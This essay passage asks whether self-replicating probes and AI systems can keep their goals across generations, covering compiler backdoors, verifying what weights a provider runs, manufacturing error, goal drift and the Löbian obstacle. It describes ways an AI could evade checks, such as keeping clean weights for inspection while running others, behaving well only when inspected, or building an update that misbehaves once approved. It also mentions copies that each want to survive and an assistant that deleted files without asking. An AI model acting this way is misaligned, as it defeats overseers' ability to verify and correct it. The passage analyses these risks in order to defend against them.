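In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how thoroughly such a fault can hide in software. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs, and programmers often use a compiler to compile its own next version. Thompson first made a compiler add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source. From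 then on, the corrupted compiler turned its own clean source code into another corrupted compiler.

Two security researchers, Karger and Schell, had described the possibility in 1974, in an evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The compiler passes the secret password on to new copies of itself, even though the password appears nowhere in the source code that serves as its blueprint. Hashing or signing the source would not have helped, because nothing in it was wrong.

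Such an elaborate fault is very unlikely to arise by accident. A checker stuck on "match" is much more likely, but it isn't heritable by itself. If the blueprint is intact and the parent's tools are sound, the offspring gets a working checker. The loss becomes permanent, leaving no descendant able to check anything, only if damage hits the part of the blueprint that describes the checker and the parent's own checker misses it.

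### Multiplying the chances of failure

Several independent checkers can make this sort of double failure extremely rare. Let *m* be the chance that one copying damages the blueprint but leaves a working machine, and *q* the chance that one checker misses the damage. With *k* checkers that fail independently, the mutation rate is

*u* = *m* × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose *m* is one in a million and *q* is one in 1,000. Among 100 billion copies, about 100,000 would be working machines with damaged blueprints. The table shows how many would get past the checkers. The last column adds a one-in-10,000 chance that all the checkers miss the damage for the same reason, such as a flaw in a shared part.

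| Checkers | Expected mutants if all failures are independent | Expected mutants with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 10.0 |

A third or fourth checker, like an extra stored copy, does almost nothing against a fault they all share. Checkers written separately may still share faults. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, different programmers wrote programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. This may happen because two programmers both get an unusually complex part of the specification wrong, as Wheeler (2009) suggests in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

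The regress need not be endless. In 1956 von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can check one another if they are reliable enough to begin with. In a simplified version, each level of nested redundancy turns a failure rate *p* into *ap*<sup>2</sup>, where *a* is a constant that depends on the design. If *a* is 100 and *p* starts at one in a million, one level reduces the failure rate to 10<sup>−10</sup> and a second to 10<sup>−18</sup>. If *p* starts above 1/*a*, which is one in 100 here, each extra level increases the failure rate. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently.

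An unrelated machine is more likely to be an independent checker than a second machine from the same parent. If the inspector descends from a branch that split off before the fault arose, it can't have inherited it, although it may still share a flaw in the original design. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system of this kind for networks of computers that jointly run an AI model. Each computer commits to its intermediate results with hashes and a signature before a random draw decides which results it must reveal. The computer also can't tell whether a request comes from a real user or an inspector, so it can't behave well only when someone is checking.

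Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler. Suppose someone suspects compiler A but has its source code and a second compiler, T, that is unlikely to contain the same trick.

1. T compiles A's source code. The result differs from A bit by bit, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. This new compiler compiles A's source code again.
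3. The tester compares the final result with A.

If A is uncorrupted, it and the compiler from step 1 follow the same rules, so they should produce identical output from the same source code. A mismatch means that A is corrupted or that another assumption has failed, such as the assumption that compiling the same code twice always gives the same result. This simple version also assumes that A compiled itself. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't corrupt this particular compilation. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that, under stated assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source code. The method worked on four compilers, including the large GCC compiler and one corrupted on purpose. A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

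A probe could use the method on its checking software if it carried a second, simpler compiler of unrelated design. Hardware is harder to check. Wheeler considers 3D printers that print many of their own parts and finds that large parts are easy to inspect but chips are not. Two good chips always differ in small ways, so a tester would need something like an electron microscope and a rule for which differences matter. Each chip would also need its own test.

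### Signatures that must outlast the journey

A digital signature is secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. If the makers fix the public key and the signature scheme at launch, both have to withstand every advance in code-breaking for as long as the fleet exists. Attacks could also come from within the fleet. A copy whose goals have shifted might want to pass altered instructions off as the original, and it could use all its intelligence to forge the signature.

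A recent case shows how quickly confidence in a scheme can collapse. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack exploits a symmetry that nobody had used before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. HAWK's designers withdrew it (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

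No working systems relied on HAWK, and the competition exists to find such flaws. An earlier candidate for post-quantum encryption, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. But the attacks are coming faster. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a new test, five AI models each broke 65 to 86 percent of a set of easier schemes, and six to 12 schemes at full strength.

On Earth, engineers can replace a broken signature scheme. A fleet of probes would have to verify that the replacement was genuine, and the obvious way is to check for a signature under the old scheme. But anyone who had broken the old scheme could forge that signature and send their own replacement. Probes that accept no updates would have to keep the scheme they had at launch.

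Makers could require several signatures that rest on unrelated mathematical problems. If each of three schemes had a 10 percent chance of being broken during the journey, the chance of all three being broken would be one in 1,000. This again assumes that the schemes fail independently, but one discovery can undermine many at once. A large quantum computer, for example, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, which is why NIST is running its competition. A fleet that never needs new orders could avoid signatures and carry just the hash of its blueprint in permanent memory. A forger who couldn't change that memory would need to find a different file with the same hash, which is also very hard but not provably impossible.

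Since 2017 researchers have been able to construct pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-1 is no longer safe against forgers. It can still detect random damage, such as that caused by radiation, because these forgeries require carefully chosen changes. Random damage would have only about a 10<sup>−48</sup> chance of passing a SHA-1 check.

### Checking what an AI system actually runs

A computer can store one file and run another. Wheeler describes a computer that shows inspectors a clean compiler but runs a corrupted one, and recommends shutting the computer down and reading its storage directly. An AI system could keep its original weights for inspection while running different ones. It could also run the original weights with a different program, numerical precision or set of hidden instructions.

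Customers of AI companies already face this problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as running a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights, skipping layers or shortening the hidden instructions. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text of the answers.

The simplest test is to run the same input through a trusted copy and compare the results. Even when everyone is honest, the results often differ slightly because different processors round numbers differently. Comparing hashes of the results would therefore often raise false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) avoids this by specifying the procedure for choosing each word so tightly that the output itself is evidence of how the provider produced it. TOPLOC, one of the methods that *From Models to Services* (2026) compares, takes fingerprints of the model's internal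 calculations that tolerate small rounding differences. It can detect a change to the model, the instructions or the numerical precision.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could get around a fingerprint check by writing any text, feeding it through the correct model and submitting the matching fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the text is consistent with a run of the model, but not that the model generated it.

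Zero-knowledge proofs show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. They offer more certainty but require more computation. The zkLLM system can prove that a model with up to 13 billion weights ran correctly, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes. A customer can also compare samples of a provider's answers with samples from the original weights. With about ten samples per prompt, one such test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across a range of alterations. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the provider's current answers with its earlier ones.

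Sampling works well against a provider who cheats routinely. If one answer in ten is wrong, 50 random checks have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer. But a changed goal might affect answers only rarely. If it affects one answer in 10,000, even 1,000 random checks have less than a 10 percent chance of catching it. The standard of proof in *FlashProve-Next* also allows a small share of the computation to fall outside the permitted limits.

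An AI system could pass even a perfect test of this kind and still have changed. One example is the office assistant that learned from its notes to delete files without asking. The hash of its weights still matches the original, and a trusted copy given the same notes would delete the same files.

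## Building a machine true to its plan

A probe with a perfect blueprint still has to build its copies with tools that cut, weld and measure imperfectly. Storage codes only correct errors in data, so they don't protect against a badly cut gear. Premise 4 is that factories can nevertheless build machines true to plan, generation after generation.

AI systems mostly avoid this problem because they don't build the computers they copy themselves to, so there is no particular reason to expect a new processor to share the old one's faults. A self-replicating probe, by contrast, builds nearly everything, including the tools that will build the next probe.

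### Reliable computing from unreliable parts

A factory needs a computer to read the blueprint and direct the work, and every part of that computer sometimes fails. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated how good the parts have to be. The basic method is to run three copies of a circuit on the same input and send their answers to a component that outputs the majority answer. This voting component also errs, with probability *ε*. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong output is

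*η*\* = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*<sup>2</sup> − 2*η*<sup>3</sup>)

where 3*η*<sup>2</sup> − 2*η*<sup>3</sup> is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong.

A long calculation repeats this step many times. Suppose the answers start out wrong 10 percent of the time. If the voting components err 1 percent of the time, successive votes reduce the error to 3.7, 1.4 and 1.1 percent, and it settles just above 1 percent. If they err 20 percent of the time, the error grows to 22, 27 and 31 percent and settles at 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. The error settles below 50 percent only if the voting components err less than one time in six.

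That figure applies to the most favourable arrangement. For circuits in general, von Neumann's proof required parts to fail less than 0.73 percent of the time, and each extra step in the calculation roughly tripled the number of parts. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> parts. A second method replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7 percent are. After every operation, an extra layer of parts brings the bundle closer to all on or all off. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 percent of operations, but a bundle of 20,000 malfunctions less than once in 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

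Von Neumann acknowledged that bundles of 20,000 were impractical in 1952. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a simpler scheme that breaks a calculation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware and passes on the most common result. A calculation of *w* operations takes about *w* log *w* operations under this scheme. The log *w* factor grows slowly because each added machine cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a roughly constant factor. A calculation of 10<sup>40</sup> operations would need only about twice as much redundancy per step as one of 10<sup>20</sup>. The scheme assumes independent errors and discrete values. Gács (1986) points out that the computer must also maintain its memory during the calculation, since stored information decays then too.

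A machine that computes reliably can still make parts inaccurately. A computer can restore a signal of 0.93 to exactly 1 because it permits only two values, 0 and 1. But a shaft can have any width, so if a lathe cuts one slightly too thin, the error can't be corrected by rounding to the nearest permitted width.

### When the tools make the tools

Living cells face a similar problem. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, contain proteins that earlier ribosomes built. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that inaccurate ribosomes could therefore build even less accurate ones until the cell dies. This *error catastrophe* affects the building machinery, whereas the biophysical chemist Manfred Eigen's error threshold concerns the copied information.

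Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give Orgel's equation for the error rate *e* from one round of building to the next:

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *E* + *αe*<sub>*t*</sub>

*E* is the baseline error rate, and *α* measures how strongly errors in the machinery cause errors in what it builds next. If *α* is below 1, the error rate settles at *E*/(1 − *α*), which is 0.2 percent when *E* is 0.1 percent and *α* is 0.5. If *α* is 1 or more, the error rate grows without limit. With the same *E* and an *α* of 1.5, it passes 6 percent in the eighth round.

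Cells make errors 1,000 to 100,000 times as often when building proteins as when copying DNA, according to *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover*. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate*, a 2026 review, cites a model in which 20 to 23 percent of newly made proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid. Even so, the error rate usually seems to stabilize. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* lists experiments from the 1980s that found no increase in such errors in ageing human cells or in ribosomes from the livers of ageing mice.

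Those tests may have been too coarse to detect a small increase. Zheng and colleagues found a link between accuracy and lifespan in yeast, though only among the longer-lived strains. Replacing one gene reduced errors by about 8 percent and lengthened life by about 9 percent. Errors may therefore contribute to the ageing of individual cells, but lines of cells have continued for billions of years. This is partly because each generation builds its proteins from DNA instead of copying its parent's proteins, and because cells break down most faulty proteins. Natural selection has also eliminated any lines that collapsed, so we can't tell from the survivors how a newly designed machine would fare.

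### Kowald's 45 generations

Kowald applies Orgel's idea to probes in what the paper calls a toy model. Let *S* be how well a probe functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each generation keep a fraction *q* of its parent's function. After *n* generations

*S* = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, a loss of 5 percent per generation. Worse probes build more slowly, and a probe with *S* at or below 0.1 can't build at all. The building time in years is

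*T* = 425 / (*S* − 0.1)

The first generation takes 500 years to build, the tenth about 850, the 30th about 3,700 and the 44th about 91,000. In the 45th, *S* falls below 0.1 and replication stops. With stars 5 light-years apart and a flight of 500 years between them, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never travel beyond 225 light-years, a distance they would have covered in 45,000 years without any loss of function. Their software has not changed, so the last probe still has its makers' goals when it stops.

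The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. A lineage crossing the galaxy in 20,000 short hops would have to keep its loss below about 0.012 percent per generation. With 200 long hops, the limit would be 1.1 percent.

A more important assumption is that each probe passes on all of its accumulated loss and then adds its own. Suppose instead that it checks its tools and corrects some of the inherited loss before it builds. A simple way to include this is

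*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *q* × *S*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*α*</sup>

Taking logarithms gives Orgel's equation, where *α* is the share of the accumulated loss that a probe passes on. Kowald's model is the case where *α* is 1. If *α* is below 1, function settles at *q*<sup>1/(1 − *α*)</sup> instead of falling towards zero.

| Share of inherited loss corrected | Function settles at | Final building time | Outcome |
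|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kowald) | – | – | Stops at generation 45 |
| 2 percent | – | – | Stops at generation 113 |
| 5 percent | 0.36 | 1,640 years | Continues indefinitely |
| 10 percent | 0.60 | 850 years | Continues indefinitely |
| 50 percent | 0.90 | 530 years | Continues indefinitely |

Correcting a twentieth of the inherited loss would be enough to keep the lineage going, but each probe would eventually take more than three times as long to build as the first.

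### Who would pay for accuracy

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the error catastrophe, but argues that no civilization would want to. Stricter standards mean more rejected parts, more inspections and more equipment, all of which take time. Living things prefer results they will live to see. Kowald estimates that even without ageing, accidents and disease would limit people to an average lifespan of about 1,000 years. A perfect fleet would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Designers would therefore choose a faster probe whose descendants eventually fail.

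Kowald's model supports this for designers who think only a few thousand years ahead. Over the first three generations, which take about 3,000 years, the loss of function delays the probes by only 91 years, so precision that added more than 30 years to each build wouldn't be worth it. Over 20 generations the delay is about 9,000 years, so designers could add almost 450 years to every build and still save time.

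The argument fails for designers whose plans depend on distant places, such as the Eudaimonians in Shulman's example, who want to create good lives in galaxies that their probes will take billions of years to reach. It also fails for designers who don't die, and *AGI and Lock-in* observes that artificial general intelligence need not age or die. Anyone who seriously wants a goal to last a million years already has the patience that Kowald thinks designers would lack.

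Kowald's argument explains why no probe has reached the solar system only if it holds for every civilization near enough to have sent one, because a single civilization willing to accept a slower design could fill the galaxy with probes. The claim that the quickest design would be unstable is also weaker than it looks. Kowald sketches the relation between accuracy and building time without calculating it, and accepts that very inaccurate parts also slow the work. If a little correction is enough to stop the decline, the quickest design might include it anyway.

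### Standards that don't come from the parent

Ellery offers two replies to Kowald. The first is that error-correcting codes would prevent the cumulative catastrophe, but this doesn't address Kowald's model, in which the data are never wrong. The second is that precise measurement and calibration could keep manufacturing accurate over the generations. This addresses the problem, but Ellery gives it only one sentence and a reference to a popular history of precision engineering.

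If the blueprint calls for a shaft 20 millimetres wide, the probe can measure the shaft and reject it if it is too thin. But the blueprint gives the width only as a number, so the probe also needs a physical standard of length. If it gets a metal ruler from its parent, the ruler is one more copied part, and errors can accumulate in it too.

Physical measurement standards have drifted even on Earth. Until 2019, scientists defined the kilogram as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed. Scientists now define the basic units by constants of nature. The second is based on the frequency of the microwaves that make a caesium-133 atom change state, and the speed of light then fixes the metre. Caesium-133 atoms are the same around every star and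 don't wear out, so a probe that builds an atomic clock and a laser could recover its makers' metre without relying on its parent's ruler.

Tools can also make things more accurate than themselves. To make a flat surface, machinists work three metal plates against one another in every pairing. Two plates can fit together when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. The method needs no flat plate to start with, so a parent with warped plates could still give its offspring flat ones.

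Such standards can stop the decline only if the instruments that read them work. A faulty instrument can misread a perfect standard and pass its error on to the next instrument, like the sensor that overstated every measurement by 1 percent. The instruments also have to measure everything that matters. Length and time are fairly easy to measure, but semiconductor purity is harder, and a weak weld might not fail until centuries after launch. Finally, the probe has to be able to replace a rejected part with a good one. If it can't, strict inspection ends the lineage, though it doesn't change the lineage's goals.

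### A bad arm that builds bad arms

A specific fault that reproduces itself could last much longer than a general decline in quality, which is limited because worn-out probes stop reproducing. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warned that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change in the DNA. His example was a defect in a lever arm that doesn't break the arm but reappears in every arm it helps to make.

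A probe built with a fault is a mutant, even if the hash of its blueprint is correct. Freitas and Merkle expect random faults to produce working variants only rarely. Living things evolved through small, random changes, so many small changes still leave them able to live. Engineers make larger changes, and their designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily. Yudkowsky wanted designers to check in advance whether any probable fault would produce another working design.

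Most inherited faults would probably only make a probe slower or clumsier. A bent arm, for example, can't change the goals stored in a file. One exception is a fault in the equipment that writes the offspring's memory. This construction error causes a copying error, which a hash check should catch.

Ellery and Eiben describe a Moon machine that 3D-prints its controllers as analogue circuits. A hash check would not catch errors in that printing. If the printer lays down every track slightly too wide, the controller's connection strengths shift, and the machine may respond differently to the same situation. If the next printer inherits the fault, every later machine will have the altered controller, even though the digital printing instructions remain correct. A digital controller is safer because it stores its connection strengths as exact numbers.

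The most serious faults may be in parts that a probe needs for its goal but not for reproduction. A Eudaimonian probe needs a detector to recognize when the race is over and it should start creating good lives. If an inherited fault disables this detector, the probes will keep expanding like Locusts, with no loss of performance that would reveal the fault. Their stored goals will be intact, as with the misaligned life detector, but they will never create the good lives. To guard against this, a parent could simulate the end of the race for each new probe and launch only those that respond correctly.

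### Marinko's doubts about materials

All of this assumes that a probe can make its own parts. Marinko thinks the difficulty starts with the ore. On Earth, industry concentrates useful elements with the help of gravity, water and air, which are largely missing on an asteroid. Smelting requires a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. Almost all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, which depends on a petrochemical industry.

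A probe would also have to work after tens of thousands of years in space. The best evidence that machines can last there comes from the Voyager probes, which have run for about 50 years. Over longer periods, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and thin metal whiskers grow out of tin and zinc. The equipment meant to repair this damage ages as well.

Readers of Marinko's essay answered some of these points. Some asteroids are already nickel and iron, a rotating probe could supply artificial gravity, and glass could insulate wires. Carbon-rich asteroids contain about 3 to 5 percent organic matter, which could be used to make plastics. One reader recalled a chemist who had worked on furnace linings for use in space and thought that a solution would take a decade or two. The same reader considered chip-making by far the biggest obstacle. But Marinko had asked for a complete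 process that turns asteroid material into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth.

If Marinko is right, most probes will fail before their goals have much chance to drift. If the obstacles are difficult but surmountable, they still affect premise 4. Ores differ from star to star, so a probe may have to use materials that its plan doesn't specify. Its inspectors then can't reject every departure from the plan, and they could mistake a harmful change for a necessary substitution.

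Carrying chips from home would make the goals safer. Chips store and run the goals, and they are among the hardest parts to inspect. If they all come from the makers' own factory, a faulty parent can't build its faults into them. But the chips for the last generation will have aged throughout the journey.

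## Identical copies whose goals diverge

A probe built exactly to a perfect blueprint can still develop different goals from other copies, contrary to premise 5. Error correction doesn't prevent learned drift, which happens even when a machine processes new information correctly. A probe that never learned anything would avoid this drift, but it would be of little use around an unfamiliar star.

The goals of identical copies can diverge in at least four ways without any copying error. Learning can change a copy's goals if they are stored in the same weights as its knowledge, and the concepts in a goal can shift. A goal can also refer to whoever holds it, so it refers to a different individual in each copy. Finally, a replicator can build improved successors instead of identical ones.

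### Goals in a file or spread through a mind

The risk from learning depends on where a system keeps its goals. If they are in a separate file, as a utility function that gives every outcome a score, learning would change the system's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, but not the scores. Finnveden, lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, told a reader that there would then be a straightforward argument for stability, because the file could be stored with enough redundancy and error correction to preserve the goals. Most of the other precautions against drift in *AGI and Lock-in* would be irrelevant. But Finnveden mostly had in mind the harder case, where the goals are spread through the whole mind. Error correction can keep such a mind exactly as it was when it was copied, but the mind has to change in order to learn.

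*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives some reason to expect the harder case. It argues that the values of living things are mostly implicit. They come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so no single utility function could replace them. A mind could still have a simpler goal stored in a separate file, but that file might leave out much of what its makers care about.

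Shared weights can cause trouble. Suppose one of a probe's weights, *w*, links a certain mineral crust to possible life. The probe multiplies *w* by the strength of the signs it sees, on a scale from 0 to 1, and refuses to mine if the result is above 0.5. At launch *w* is 1, and each barren world lowers it by 1 percent. After 69 barren worlds *w* is below 0.5, and even the strongest signs no longer stop the probe from mining. The lower *w* may be quite accurate as a belief about crusts, but it also makes the probe accept more risk to living things, which nothing it has learned justifies. A probe that was identical at launch but visited other worlds may still have a *w* near 1 and refuse to mine the same planet.

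This kind of drift might be rare in well-designed systems. People's goals change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes helped their ancestors. Developers needn't build these tendencies into AI. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if a system explicitly aims at almost exactly what its training rewards, it is unclear why training would favour a change of goals.

Voting can also correct for drift that is effectively random. If 21 copies with different histories vote on a decision, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted on that issue, the chance that most have drifted is about one in 740,000. But copies that all learn the same lesson may drift in the same direction. For example, if every copy has visited 69 barren worlds, they will all vote to mine.

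### When the concepts change

Even a goal stored in a separate file has to refer to things in the world, and the system's ideas about those things can change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it unable to tell which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after *ontology*, an agent's model of what the world contains. A hash check on the goal file would not detect the problem, because the file has not changed.

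De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate the goal. Let *U*(*t*) be the score of state *t* in the old model, and let *φ*(*t*|*s*) be the probability that state *s* in the new model corresponds to *t*. The score of *s* is then

*U*′(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *φ*(*t*|*s*) × *U*(*t*)

The difficulty is finding *φ*, the translation between the old and new models. A good translation lets each model simulate the other. An agent should be able to convert a new state into old terms, predict an action's effect with the old model, convert the result back and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. De Blanc's program searches for the translation with the smallest mismatch.

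In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. The best translation in ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, which seems sensible.

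The same translation works less well for a goal about the inside of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, after the translation it would score the fourth place at 1 and the middle at about 0.5, although the original goal doesn't specify whether the middle should count. The search began from random values and found several different solutions, so two identical probes that each ran it once might translate the same goal differently.

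De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Designers could translate a goal into many possible models before switching the agent on, but that only helps with discoveries they can anticipate. They could also define the goal only by the agent's sensor readings, which no discovery makes obsolete. De Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the world and not the readings, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces the readings. The Eudaimonians' goal is much harder to translate than one about a place in a corridor, because their probes would have to decide what counts as a happy person after billions of years of new science.

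### Copies that each want to survive

Some goals diverge at the moment of copying. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Suppose a probe carries two identical emulations of its founder, and a power failure leaves enough energy to run only one. Each wants itself to survive, so their goals conflict even though their files are identical. Error correction would preserve this conflict because it only keeps the files from changing.

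The remedy is to give each copy a goal that does not favor the copy that holds it. If both emulations wanted "at least one of us" to survive, they could toss a coin to decide which one does. Copies with a shared goal may still protect themselves in order to achieve it, but they have reason to give way to a copy that is more likely to succeed.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI doesn't value its own survival at the expense of others, because it lacks living things' drive to maintain themselves. That is less reassuring about probes, which have to gather energy and materials to keep working. A designer could easily give every probe the order "protect yourself" without considering what happens when two need the same spare part.

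### The Löbian obstacle

Makers may also want each generation to be better than the last. A probe that improves its successors can't copy its mind unchanged. It has to judge whether a new mind, which it has never run and which may be smarter than it is, will pursue the same goals.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a probe reasons in a formal system *S*, a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic, and acts only if it can prove in *S* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that thinks faster but uses the same system and follows the same rule.

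1. The probe can't work out all of the successor's future actions. If it could, it wouldn't need a cleverer successor.
2. It does know that the successor will act only after proving in *S* that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, it needs the principle "if *S* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove "if *S* proves *X*, then *X*" only when *S* can also prove *X* itself. The probe can therefore establish the principle only for actions that it could prove safe directly, and not for all actions in general.
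5. The probe can't approve the successor, even though the successor reasons by exactly the same rules.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves *X*, then *X*", and add the assumption that *X* is false. The enlarged system can then prove that *S* doesn't prove *X*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's result the enlarged system is inconsistent. Since assuming that *X* is false leads to a contradiction, *S* proves *X*.

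A stronger system can prove a weaker one trustworthy, so a probe could approve a successor that used a weaker system. That successor could then approve only an even weaker one. Each generation would use up one layer of trust, so the first probe in a lineage of 20,000 generations would need 20,000 layers. The obstacle applies even to exact copies, since they reason in the same system, *S*. Makers could allow exact copying without a proof, but then the design could never improve.

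### What later work resolved

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, solved the problem for a helper that only proves theorems. Without a solution, a machine has to check every step of any proof its helper reports. Weaver's system can prove that all its own theorems are "assertible", meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. Weaver then adds a rule that if *X* permits an action, so does "*X* is assertible". The system avoids contradiction because it has no general principle that assertible statements are true. Löb's theorem also causes problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two replacements that avoid them.

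A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the first agent has to endorse all its future judgements at once. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver adds another, in which each agent's standard contains a number exactly one larger than the next agent's. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so these numbers have no definite values. Weaver thinks such oddities are probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

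An agent can also trust its successors too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, where an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose a probe has to send one signal home but can do it on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the signal goes out, so it does nothing, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way.

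Probability offers a way around Löb's theorem, which doesn't apply to agents that deal in degrees of belief. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It trusts its own future beliefs in roughly this sense:

*P*<sub>now</sub>(*X* | *P*<sub>later</sub>(*X*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

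If the reasoner learns that it will later give *X* a probability above *p*, it gives *X* a probability of about *p* or more now. The theorem blurs the later probability slightly, because otherwise a statement such as "my later self will give this statement a probability below *p*" would break the rule. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) acknowledges that such guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that the reasoner is not a decision-making method. The theorem also concerns trust in beliefs, and a successor with excellent beliefs could still have different goals.

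*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper's most realistic version doesn't require the agent to predict its own later actions, but it assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which the paper compares to knowing the value of a chess move before finding the move. An agent that is indifferent to a modification could still make it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the harder case of a successor more intelligent than its maker.

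In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) objects that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This seems right for a probe, since any proof that its successor will behave well around a new star depends on a model of that star and its planets. If so, the Löbian obstacle rules out a certainty that the probe could never have had anyway. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise settles for approximate trust over a limited period. In practice, the probe would then have to rely heavily on testing.

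### Updates that pass every test

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can always reach a verdict, approve every improvement and approve nothing else. For any such test, someone could write a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected. A test that demands a valid proof of improvement never approves a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a human.

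Most real tests have a time limit, which defeats the self-testing program but leaves another weakness. Suppose a system can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and removes the ability to do another. After five updates the system scores 5, but it can do only five tasks. Every update raised the score and left the system able to do fewer tasks, although nobody was trying to cheat. If the slow tasks included working out what the makers would have wanted, a lineage could lose that ability while every generation scored higher than the last. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

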